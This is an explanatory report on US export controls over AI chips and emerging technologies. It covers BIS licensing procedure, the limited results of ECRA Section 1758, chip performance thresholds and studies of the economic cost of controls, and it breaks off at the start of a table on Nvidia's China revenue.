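# Obstacles to export controls on emerging technologies, and the trade-offs of denying them

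## What is an export control, and who decides on one?

An export control is a government rule that bars sellers from sending a particular good, piece of software or kind of know-how abroad without official permission. States routinely apply such rules to weapons. Dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, are harder cases, and the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence are among the most contested. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to these chips and to the machines that make them. These restrictions are a denial-based policy, meant to gain security by keeping a rival from obtaining a technology rather than by out-innovating the rival or bargaining with it.

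Politicians in both American parties support using export controls to deny access to emerging technologies. But controls have often come late, the executive branch has reversed some of them, and chips have reached prohibited buyers. This is partly because a control has several parts that officials can adjust separately, and many people influence those decisions.

The United States has two export control systems. The State Department leads on weapons and other inherently military goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles dual-use items. It writes the rules, issues the licences and investigates violations.

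### The parts of a control

Under BIS's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, an exporter first checks the item and then its destination. The Commerce Control List divides goods into ten categories, such as electronics or lasers and sensors, and gives each controlled item a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. Basic commercial goods are labelled EAR99 and generally need no licence. BIS also sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5, which appears throughout the chip rules, contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A chip that needs no licence for export to an ally can need one for China.

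Whether an export needs a licence can depend on the buyer and the end use as well as the country. The Entity List names foreign organisations that US officials reasonably believe are involved, or are likely to become involved, in activities against US security or foreign policy. Exports to them need a licence. A committee of several departments decides who goes on the list, which has grown quickly. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, counts 465 additions in fiscal 2023, up from 185 ten years earlier. An item that would otherwise need no licence can also require one if the exporter knows that it will go into, say, a Chinese supercomputer.

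These controls still apply to an item after it leaves the country. They cover its re-export from one foreign country to another and its transfer between owners within a foreign country. Through the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also control goods that foreign firms make abroad with US technology or equipment.

If an export matches a control on item, destination, user or use, the seller needs a licence, but the export is not yet banned. The officials who read the application follow a separate instruction, called the licence review policy, in deciding whether to grant the licence. The policy may be a presumption of denial, under which they refuse unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason, or case-by-case review, under which they judge each application on its facts. The choice between the two can determine whether any trade takes place.

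In January 2026 BIS loosened a control by changing only the review policy. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, if applicants meet certain conditions. The chips stayed on the control list, China stayed in Group D:5, and every sale still needed a licence. Applicants must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the volume shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that forbidden parties cannot use the chips remotely.

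BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. The change covers only exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chip for a data centre in a third country still faces a presumption of denial.

Officials can tighten a control the same way, without changing the list. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the chipmaker SMIC and the telecoms firm Huawei, while BIS granted 16 in the last three quarters of 2025. The report favours the current administration over its predecessor, and counts of approvals mean little without counts of applications. Still, the first figure shows that suppliers can get licences to sell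 to companies on the Entity List.

### Who holds the authority

Congress granted the authority to control exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which passed as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Before ECRA, presidents had used emergency powers to keep the rules of a lapsed 1979 law in force. Under ECRA the President "shall control" exports of items within US jurisdiction, relying on the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads as appropriate. Congress left most of the substance open, including which goods to restrict and how strictly, but Section 1758 requires the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational" technologies.

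BIS writes the rules on the President's behalf, and it can do so quickly because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal, take comments and wait before a rule takes effect. The January 2026 change therefore applied from the day it was published. This speed is useful when a threat is new, but it also lets later officials undo a rule just as quickly.

Defense, State and Energy review licence applications. Energy focuses mainly on nuclear proliferation, and Defense on items that BIS controls for national security or "regional stability". State covers items controlled for either of those two reasons, as well as missiles, terrorism, crime control and sanctions. BIS controls the advanced chips for regional stability, so their review falls mainly to Defense and State.

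The White House is above all of them, and decisions on chips have sometimes started there. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, and BIS issued the rule to carry this out on 15 January, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau describes its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. ECRA does not name the Treasury among the departments the President is to rely on.

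Practice at the working level can also depart from the formal order. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, citing Bloomberg, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, insists on personally examining nearly every licence application.

### One application, step by step

An American firm that wants to sell controlled chips to a company in China files an application with BIS, which charges no fee. The processing period starts when BIS registers the application, and the timetable is in the part of the regulations titled *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*.

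BIS has nine days to check that the firm has classified the chip correctly, ask for any missing documents, and either settle the matter itself or refer the file to the other departments at the same time. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite the legal basis. If a department doesn't answer in time, it is treated as having no objection.

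If everyone agrees, BIS issues the licence or tells the firm it intends to refuse. The firm has 20 days to respond to a notice of refusal. Unless BIS tells it otherwise, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day, and the firm then has another 45 days to appeal.

Disagreement between departments sends the case up a ladder:

1. The Operating Committee brings together officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, makes the decision within 14 days of the deadline for recommendations. A dissenting department has five days to appeal.
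2. The Advisory Committee on Export Policy decides by majority vote within 11 days. An appeal to it must come in writing from an official in a post that requires Senate confirmation. Dissenters again have five days.
3. The Export Administration Review Board consists of the four departments' secretaries, with the Commerce Secretary in the chair. Only the head of a department can bring a case here. The board votes within 11 days.
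4. The head of a department that loses at the board has five days to appeal to the President.

Together with the first nine and thirty days, these periods total exactly 90 days, the limit within which BIS must resolve an application or refer it to the President. The escalation process somewhat favours Commerce, because its appointee makes the first ruling and a department that objects has to take up the time of increasingly senior officials to overturn it. On a board with four voters, a Defense Secretary who wants a refusal needs two colleagues to agree.

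An application can also take well over 90 days without breaking the limit, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, US officials check on a buyer abroad, or another government gives assurances about the end use. Congress said in ECRA that it hoped most decisions would take 30 days. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of exporters by a Washington think tank, reports an average of 38 days in fiscal 2023. BIS's figures are 60 days for 2024 and 62 for 2025, when it processed about 30,500 applications. These averages combine routine sales with contested ones, which draw the complaints about delay. A July 2026 letter to BIS, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, cites reports of applications held beyond the legal limit.

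BIS rarely refuses applications outright. It denied 2% of the 37,943 applications it handled in fiscal 2023, according to Marine Link, a shipping news site. Firms that expect a presumption of denial have little reason to apply, and many approvals come with conditions, so the low denial rate doesn't mean that BIS is lenient.

GAO found the process weakest in its handling of those conditions. Defense officials said BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. The officials discovered this only later, while looking up precedents for new applications. BIS acknowledged five of the cases and said the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the transaction. Few staff at the reviewing departments can open the classified site that holds BIS's background reports on foreign buyers. Some officials told GAO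 that they had recommended denial simply to trigger the dispute procedure, because BIS shares more information there, so some of the recorded disagreement between departments may be an attempt to get information.

### Security and commerce in one statute

Officials at each of these levels work under a 2018 statute that includes both security and export competitiveness as goals but does not settle how to balance them. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) calls this balance a complex problem that Congress and the executive branch have faced for decades.

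ECRA's statement of policy commits the government to preserve American military superiority and to restrict items that would harm US security by contributing significantly to another country's military potential. But officials may use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as necessary. Congress treated technological leadership as part of national security in its own right, and reasoned that this leadership depends on American firms being competitive in global markets. Officials must therefore keep evaluating how controls affect that leadership, and avoid damaging it.

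The statute also covers foreign availability, the degree to which a buyer can get a comparable item from a country that does not control it. Congress judged that controls by one country alone are generally less effective where foreign suppliers widely offer the item, and that officials should limit such controls to protecting specific US interests. It preferred controls shared with other governments, like those the Western allies coordinated during the Cold War through CoCom, their committee on exports to the Soviet bloc.

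These aims conflict in the case of chips. Sales to China help fund American firms' research, so refusing a sale may weaken the leadership that the law protects, while allowing it may supply a military programme. Congress did not rank the objectives or provide a common measure for comparing them. It required officials to use the authority only in furtherance of "all of the objectives" listed, which, read literally, would rule out almost any control with a serious commercial cost. That clause has little force in court, because ECRA also exempts these decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual route for challenging an agency.

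The licensing provisions of the U.S. Code fix the outcome in one case, requiring BIS to refuse a licence for any export that would have a significant negative impact on the US defence industrial base. Otherwise, the balance depends on who is in office and what they believe about the market, and the statute can be used to justify either loosening or tightening controls on chips. BIS justified the January 2026 loosening by the need to maintain American technological superiority, and in its announcement Kessler argued that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Yet the bureau's annual report, completed after that rule, lists the 2025 restriction of a far weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, among the bureau's achievements.

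### How BIS measures a chip

How much weaker the H20 is depends on the yardstick. Since October 2023 BIS has relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which a technical note to entry 3A090 defines as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is the basic step in neural network arithmetic. The 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number. Including it stops a chip from scoring higher merely by working with shorter, less precise numbers.

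Manufacturers' figures already count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the calculation is the advertised operations per second times the bit length. However, Nvidia's headline numbers assume "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros and doubles the nominal speed, while the BIS definition uses the rate without it. Nvidia's data sheet for the server version of the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, which means 1,979 trillion without. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of eight gives 15,832. The table repeats the calculation for the H200, using Nvidia's data sheet, and for the H20, using its widely reported specifications.

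| Chip | 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP because they share a processor. The H200's advantage is larger and faster memory, which TPP doesn't measure. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of their TPP but moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which matters a great deal when a trained model is answering queries. The October 2023 rule set the main threshold at 4,800, with a lower tier that began at 2,400 for chips of the H20's density, and Nvidia deliberately kept the chip's score 32 points below that lower tier.

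BIS's January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, so all three chips in the table qualify on performance. BIS has since applied TPP to whole data centres, with a threshold of 12 million in its remote-access rule of November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100s would reach that threshold.

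### The chip controls in outline, 2022 to 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues its first broad controls on advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- 25 October 2023: BIS publishes revised chip thresholds in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- December 2024: BIS widens its reach over foreign-made goods in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*.
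- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes a worldwide licensing scheme, the "AI Diffusion Rule", in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).
- April 2025: BIS imposes a licence requirement on the H20.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and stops enforcing it, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier records.
- August 2025: Nvidia reports its first licences to ship the H20 to Chinese customers.
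- 2 September 2025: BIS revokes standing authorisations that let certain chip factories in China receive US equipment without individual licences.
- 30 September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies.
- 10 November 2025: BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year, in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China for a 25% fee.
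- 15 January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review.
- 31 May 2026: BIS guidance (2026) reminds exporters that advanced chips for companies headquartered in China still need a licence.
- 19 November 2026: BIS restricts large-scale remote access to chips and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

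## Why did the 2018 law on emerging technologies produce so few controls?

In Section 1758 of ECRA, Congress told the government to find "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security but missing from the main control lists, and to restrict their export. BIS began in 2018 with fourteen broad fields, including artificial intelligence, robotics and quantum technology. Three years later it had controlled 37 technologies, nearly all of them specific items that other governments had agreed to control too. BIS did not use Section 1758 when it restricted AI chips in October 2022.

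### What Congress ordered

Section 1758 grew out of a dispute about foreign investment. In 2018 Congress was also rewriting the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of agencies that reviews foreign acquisitions for security risks. Supporters of that bill wanted CFIUS to review some overseas joint ventures, which they saw as effectively acquisitions, according to *Commerce Launches Rulemaking Process on Foundational Technologies*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, a note from the law firm Akin Gump, describes Section 1758 as a response to concerns about a key element of the bill.

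Congress modelled the section on a procedure that BIS had created in 2012. BIS could put a quick, temporary control on an unlisted item of military or intelligence value while the government persuaded allies to follow. The procedure had worked for at least one item. The *Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter* (2021), who was then acting head of BIS, describes how BIS temporarily controlled certain parts for making tritium, which is used in nuclear weapons, while it worked with other nuclear suppliers on a shared control.

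Under the section, as it stands in the U.S. Code, the President leads a "regular, ongoing" process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify the technologies. They must take into account:

- how far foreign countries are developing the technology;
- how a control would affect its development in the United States;
- how well a control would limit its spread abroad.

The process must include a period for public comment. Commerce then sets the control, which must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The State Department must propose each technology to the relevant multilateral regime, one of four groups of governments that agree on common control lists. If the regime hasn't listed the technology after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether to keep a control that only the United States applies.

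A technology identified in this way also counts as "critical" for CFIUS, so some foreign investors must notify the committee before they buy into a company that works on it. Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational", and it set no deadline for the first results.

### From fourteen fields to a few dozen items

BIS opened the process in November 2018 with *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), a request for public comment. It listed fourteen fields, from hypersonics to logistics, with examples that were mostly only a few words long. The AI field had eleven examples, including "computer vision", "natural language processing" and "AI chipsets". BIS also asked the public how it should define an emerging technology. It received 246 responses, according to *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a staff report for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission,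 which advises Congress.

BIS requested comment on foundational technologies in August 2020, two years after the law passed. In *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020), it mentioned chipmaking equipment, lasers, sensors and underwater systems as possibilities, and again asked for help defining the term.

Meanwhile, BIS published four rules that added items to the Commerce Control List. In January 2020 it put a one-year control on software that uses neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery, and later renewed the control for another year. In June 2020 it listed 24 items connected with chemical and biological weapons. These came from the Australia Group, the regime for chemical and biological items, and Rafaelof observed that they did not appear to fall within any of the fourteen fields.

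Rafaelof concluded in June 2021 that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". Pelter replied before the commission that September. He counted 37 emerging technologies and explained that BIS had never planned a separate list, because each technology goes onto the existing one. But he said the regimes had adopted 36 of the 37. ECRA describes the work under Section 1758 as additional to the normal updating of regime lists, so it is unclear how many of those 36 controls would have existed without it. BIS had not yet identified any foundational technologies.

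In May 2022 BIS stopped distinguishing "emerging" from "foundational" technologies. In a proposed rule on marine toxins, *Commerce Control List* (2022), it acknowledged that the distinction had sometimes delayed controls and announced that it would call every technology it identified a "Section 1758 technology". BIS said in a press release (2022) that the single label gave it the most flexibility.

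BIS controlled four more technologies that August through *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). The Wassenaar Arrangement is the regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods. BIS controlled the toxins in January 2023 through *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions from 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023).

The largest later addition came in September 2024 with *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), which covers quantum, semiconductor and 3D-printing items. The rule created 18 new entries on the control list, according to *BIS Issues New Controls on Quantum Computing, Advanced Technologies* (2024), a note by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. The rule is only partly linked to Section 1758. BIS cited the section's requirement to seek multilateral listing, but put the controls into effect at once and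 took comments afterwards.

| Date | What BIS controlled | Number | Other governments involved |
|---|---|---:|---|
| May 2019 to October 2020 | Mostly specific items, including chemical and biological ones and the imagery software | 37 technologies | Regimes adopted 36 |
| August 2022 | Two semiconductor materials, chip-design software and an engine technology | 4 technologies | Wassenaar Arrangement |
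| January 2023 | Marine toxins | 4 technologies | Australia Group |
| September 2024 | Quantum, semiconductor and 3D-printing items | 18 list entries | Several partner countries, outside the regimes |

That makes at least 45 technologies by early 2023, plus the 18 entries from 2024, each of which can cover several items. An exact total is hard to establish. BIS's public page, *Emerging Technologies*, explains the term "1758 technologies" but does not list them.

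### Why each control took so long

Deciding whether a technology was "emerging" or "foundational" caused some of the delay, as the toxins show. They occur in nature, so officials could call them foundational, but new methods had made them easier to synthesise and purify, so officials could also call them emerging. The category is also unclear when one company is already producing a technology that its competitors are still developing. The choice made no difference to the control, since ECRA treats both categories alike.

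Officials also lacked an agreed purpose. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at Commerce from 2010 to 2017 and created the 2012 procedure, described this problem in his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021). When the purpose is to stop missile proliferation, engineers can take a missile apart and list the components, software and know-how it needs. No one can take "artificial intelligence" apart this way, because much of it is know-how that researchers around the world develop with widely available tools. The list also depends on what the government wants to prevent. A control meant to slow China's military would cover different items from one meant to protect America's commercial lead or to stop surveillance of minorities. Congress had not defined "national security" in the 2018 law, and Wolf argued that until an administration defined it,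 no one could tell whether BIS was moving too slowly or too fast.

The three statutory tests then require evidence that the government often doesn't have. To judge foreign development, officials need to know what laboratories and companies abroad can already make. To judge the effect on American research, they have to predict how a field would develop under a restriction not yet imposed. To judge effectiveness, they need both, along with an estimate of whether foreign suppliers would supply the technology instead. The tests also overlap, so foreign availability can count against a control under all three. If foreign companies already sell a technology, an American control will do little to stop its spread and may cost American developers sales that pay for research. Pelter said the United States was only one of several leaders in many of the fields, and that China was a near-peer in many.

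Public comment partly remedies this lack of information, because companies know far more than officials about what their competitors sell, but it is slow. In September 2022, BIS requested comments on automated peptide synthesisers, which assemble short chains of amino acids (*BIS Proposes Designating Automated Peptide Synthesizers as a Section 1758 Technology*, The National Law Review). It proposed a control in April 2023 and asked for comments again. Wolf read Section 1758 as requiring BIS to propose a rule before imposing any unilateral control of this kind. BIS has more freedom when a regime has already agreed to list an item. In August 2022, it controlled three of the four Wassenaar technologies immediately and invited comments only on the chip-design software.

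Few people were available to do the work. In its 2021 budget request, BIS asked Congress for five more positions for it. Congress had also told the bureau to use its outside committee of experts. BIS began recruiting new members for the committee in August 2018, but the committee did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020.

The preference for multilateral listing added a delay that BIS could not control. Wassenaar decides by consensus among more than 40 governments, including Russia's. Its members agreed on the four technologies in December 2021, and BIS took eight more months to publish the controls, even though it had separated them from the meeting's other decisions to save time. Another obstacle is that the regimes exist to control items with an identifiable link to weapons. With rare exceptions, Wolf said, they have no mandate to restrict a commercial technology on the grounds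 of strategic competition with China. Section 1758 therefore directed officials towards bodies that could not list many of the technologies Congress was worried about. The trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported that Pelter told the commission BIS would consider ways to go faster but would not abandon the multilateral work to do so.

### Too early or too late

More staff would not have solved the problem of timing. While a technology is new, officials don't know which of its uses will matter, so they must write either a broad control that catches harmless research or a narrow one that may miss the important uses. Once the uses are clear, companies in several countries may already be selling it. Pelter told the commission that emerging technologies may exist only in theory, while foundational ones are already in production, often abroad. Some of the foundational ones, he said,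 are items that the regimes had stopped controlling because they had become so widely available.

Language software shows how hard it is to control a technology early. In 2018, BIS gave machine translation as its example of natural language processing. A control limited to translation would probably have missed the general-purpose language models that followed, while a control on the whole field would have covered search engines and spelling checkers. By the time it was clear from the models which uses mattered, companies in China and elsewhere were building their own.

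In August 2022, BIS did act early by controlling technology for pressure gain combustion, a way of burning fuel that could make gas turbines over 10% more efficient. BIS knew of no engine in production that used the method, but engineers could already describe the physics precisely, and the military benefits, such as longer flights on the same fuel, were easy to foresee.

The chip-design software in the same rule was harder to define. BIS wanted to control programs "specially designed" for gate-all-around transistors, a new type that chipmakers need for their most advanced processes. But design programs have many uses, and BIS acknowledged that it could be difficult to tell which ones met that description. It delayed the control by 60 days on the advice of its technical committees, and asked the industry which features mattered.

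### Quantum computing under the three tests

Quantum computers use the physics of very small systems to perform some calculations that are impractical on ordinary computers. BIS named "quantum computing" in its November 2018 notice and imposed controls on quantum computers and related materials and electronics in September 2024. The 2024 rule shows how each statutory test affects a control.

The United States had reason not to act alone, because several allied countries also build quantum hardware. If it had restricted its own companies first, Chinese buyers could have turned to suppliers in those countries. BIS instead negotiated outside the regimes with partner governments until several had adopted matching controls. This avoided the need for consensus at Wassenaar but still took years.

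The most awkward test was a control's effect on American research. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A strict quantum control would therefore have required laboratories to obtain licences for many of their staff. BIS instead issued a general licence that lets them share quantum technology and software with employees and other researchers from countries such as China, provided they report annually and the person is not on a prohibited list. According to its press release, the annual reports give the government oversight for national security reasons, and BIS added separate exclusions for some of this sharing to avoid disrupting ongoing research. The general licence spares laboratories many individual applications, but it also lets Chinese nationals working in them learn about technology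 that China cannot readily import. BIS asked for comments on what would happen if it withdrew the licence.

On effectiveness, BIS required a licence for exports to every country except those with equivalent controls. This exemption gives other governments a reason to adopt the controls, because their companies can then buy from American suppliers without a licence. Applications for China face a presumption of denial. By these tests, the 2024 rule was much better designed than anything BIS could have issued alone in 2018, but it came almost six years after the notice.

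### Was BIS failing, or being careful?

Rafaelof argued that the delay had left American companies free to export technologies that BIS had named as candidates for control. She also wrote that the missing lists handicapped CFIUS, and cited an estimate that American AI start-ups had raised just over $17 billion from foreign investors in 2019 and 2020. Some of those deals, she wrote, would probably have required a filing if there had been a list.

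The criticism is stronger on the gap in export controls than on harm to CFIUS, for which the evidence is mixed. The committee can also review deals that no one has reported to it. In May 2020 it stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic exoskeletons, from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors, although BIS had not listed the technology. Lawyers told Export Compliance Daily in 2021 that the missing definitions had not slowed the committee's search for unreported deals.

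Rafaelof ended the report by asking whether Commerce was the right department for the job. According to a summary by Cotoia, a compliance consultant at the Volkov Law Group, the commission itself proposed in November 2021 that Congress create a Technology Transfer Review Group in the Executive Office of the President, chaired by the Defense Secretary, to identify the most sensitive technologies. This would have given the first decision to an official whose main concern is military advantage, whereas Commerce also promotes trade. The group would still have had to decide what it was trying to prevent and find out what foreign companies could make. BIS still does the work, through an Emerging Technology Division that assesses a technology's maturity, supply chain and availability abroad.

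The defence of BIS is that a hasty list would have been worse than a short one. Wolf, by then a partner at a law firm that advises exporters but speaking for himself, urged Congress to be "patient" and to fund the work. In his view, a mistaken unilateral control sends income and investment to foreign competitors without depriving China of the item. He also warned that companies may move their research abroad if the government announces plans for a control before it takes effect. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, another body advising Congress, took a middle position. NSCAI (2021) called for modernised export controls but warned that it would be difficult to protect AI without hindering commerce and open research, which it regarded as American strengths.

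Wolf's argument is convincing for fields such as machine learning, where no one has described a workable list. It doesn't explain why BIS took two years to ask what "foundational" meant, or why it spent years on a distinction that the law did not require. Wolf told the commission that he did not know the reason for the two-year delay.

### Why AI chips moved faster

The November 2018 notice also listed "AI chipsets", but BIS did not restrict them for almost four years. Once the Biden administration had decided to act, it moved within weeks. In August 2022 BIS wrote to Nvidia and AMD, the main American designers of such chips, to say they needed licences to sell their most powerful products to China. The general rule followed in October.

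Officials could do this because a chip is a physical product with a published speed. They could set a threshold that any exporter could check against a data sheet, which is impossible for "computer vision". Only a few companies designed the best chips, even fewer could manufacture them, and the factories depended on equipment from a handful of firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. So foreign availability, which had held back many candidates under Section 1758, was a much weaker objection to chip controls, at least at first.

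The administration had also decided what the controls were for. Wolf had recommended that a senior official publicly define what national security meant for such controls. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. BIS issued the October rule three weeks later.

Finally, BIS controlled the chips outside Section 1758. It cited "regional stability", a ground it can use without a regime's agreement, and relied on ECRA's general exemption from advance notice and comment. This freed it from Section 1758's public-comment step and from the duty to propose the chips to a regime. Section 1758 was also poorly suited to the chips. Congress wrote it mainly for transfers of know-how, and Commerce need not require a licence under it when a company sells a finished product that it generally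 offers to its customers, as Nvidia does with its chips.

The chips were not an emerging technology by 2022, since companies around the world had been training AI models on them for years. A late control could still have an effect because knowledge of how to use the chips had spread much further than the ability to make them.

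## What does denial cost the country that imposes it?

The first cost of an export control falls on the companies that lose sales. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a study by a Washington think tank that wants chip controls kept to a minimum, puts American chip companies' sales to China at $77 billion in 2024, about a quarter of their worldwide revenue. Critics of controls worry more about losing the research this income pays for than about the income itself. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* warned that the chip controls may undercut the aims of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking.

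### From a lost sale to a lost lead

The argument runs through five effects, and each depends on conditions that may not hold.

- **Lost sales.** The buyer must have wanted the item, and the seller must be unable to sell the same output to someone else.
- **Less research.** The company must pay for research out of current income, and must prefer cutting it to borrowing or paying shareholders less.
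- **Smaller scale.** Designing a chip costs the same however many the company sells, so losing a market raises the design cost per chip. This matters only if the lost market is a large part of total sales.
- **Designing out.** Customers in other countries may remove American parts from their products to escape US re-export rules. They need a comparable part from elsewhere, and redesign must cost them less than compliance.
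- **Stronger rivals.** Foreign companies must be able to make a good enough substitute in sufficient volume, and their own governments must let them sell it.

ITIF's study assumes most of these conditions. It models a complete halt in chip sales to China, which goes far beyond present controls, and has American companies losing all $77 billion of those sales in the first year. ITIF multiplies that loss by 17.7%, the share of revenue that the industry spends on research, and estimates that research spending would fall by about $14 billion from $56 billion. It then divides the lost sales among the other suppliers in proportion to their shares of each product market, which gives South Korean companies $21 billion, European companies $15 billion and Chinese companies $9 billion.

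That method assumes that foreign companies can replace everything the Americans sold and that Washington doesn't use the foreign direct product rule to stop them, although BIS already applies that rule to advanced chips. In ITIF's mildest case, where controls on listed companies remove a tenth of sales to China, the loss is about $8 billion in revenue and $1 billion in research. ITIF names no funder, and much of its data comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group.

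Two other forecasts also describe policies that the government hasn't adopted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published an estimate of losses of $83 billion a year and 124,000 jobs if chip sales to China fell to zero. ITIF (2019) predicted that strict controls on emerging technologies would cost between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion over five years. BIS never imposed controls that broad, so nobody can check the ITIF forecast against results.

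### What American suppliers lost

The evidence is better on what happened to companies whose customers BIS did restrict. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) followed American suppliers of Chinese organisations that BIS had added to the Entity List or two related lists. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the study, whose authors work there, at the Federal Reserve Board and at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

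They began with share prices, using 250 events between 2010 and 2022 that affected 156 suppliers. For each event, they compared the supplier's share price with what standard market models predicted, from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after. The shares fell 2.5% further than predicted, mostly within the first few days. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, which they multiplied by 156 to reach a total of about $130 billion. The total reflects what investors expected over the companies' whole future, not an annual loss, and may include fear of controls still to come.

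The authors then compared the suppliers' accounts with those of similar companies that also exported to China, from three years before a listing to three years after. Revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level, and banks cut term lending to the suppliers and charged them higher rates. Capital spending did not change significantly, which the authors take as a sign that the companies' long-term opportunities were largely intact. Leaving out 17 suppliers whose shares had reacted more sharply to a later listing than to the first may have inflated these estimates, though the authors report similar but noisier results with them included.

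Over the three years, the suppliers gained no significant number of buyers in the United States to replace the customers they had lost, and the share of their customers in allied countries did not rise. They also ended 50% to 75% more of their relationships with Chinese companies that BIS had not listed than comparable exporters did, perhaps because they feared that these customers would pass goods on to listed ones. The listed Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and non-American companies that already sold to them earned more. So there is good evidence for two parts of the argument, lost sales and gains for rivals.

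The losses also reach investors who never chose to bet on China. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, November 2025, revised April 2026) found that mutual funds holding the affected shares had lower and more volatile returns.

### Does less revenue mean less research?

Crosignani and colleagues did not measure the effect on research spending, which matters most for technological leadership. Andreas Schumacher, a visiting fellow at CSIS, measured it in *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, which CSIS published without naming a sponsor. He used managers' statements to investors to sort the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares into those affected by controls and those not affected. He then compared each group's research spending in the two years before a control with the two years after.

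After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, the affected companies and the others both raised research spending by about 30%. After the October 2022 chip controls, the affected companies raised theirs by 68% and the others by 27%.

The comparison does not show that controls encourage research. The 2022 rules mainly affected companies selling to AI data centres, just as that market took off. Schumacher offers this as one explanation for the growth in research, along with government subsidies, continued access to the most demanding customers, and profits large enough to absorb a loss. The comparison can't show whether research would have grown even faster without the controls. It also covers only companies in the index in September 2024, so it may omit some that controls had badly weakened. But the result does count against the simple argument that a company that loses Chinese revenue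 must cut its research in proportion.

The Federal Reserve economists' results are compatible with this. They studied many industries over more than a decade, most of it before the AI boom. A company can also lose profit and staff while protecting its research budget.

### Nvidia without China

The figures below, from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, show the company's revenue by the location of customers' headquarters. Its fiscal year ends in late January. The figures begin after the first chip controls of October 2022 because Nvidia adopted this method only in 2025 and recast just the two previous years in the same table.

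| Fiscal year | Main change for Nvidia's sales to China | China and Hong Kong ($bn) | Total ($bn) | China's share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
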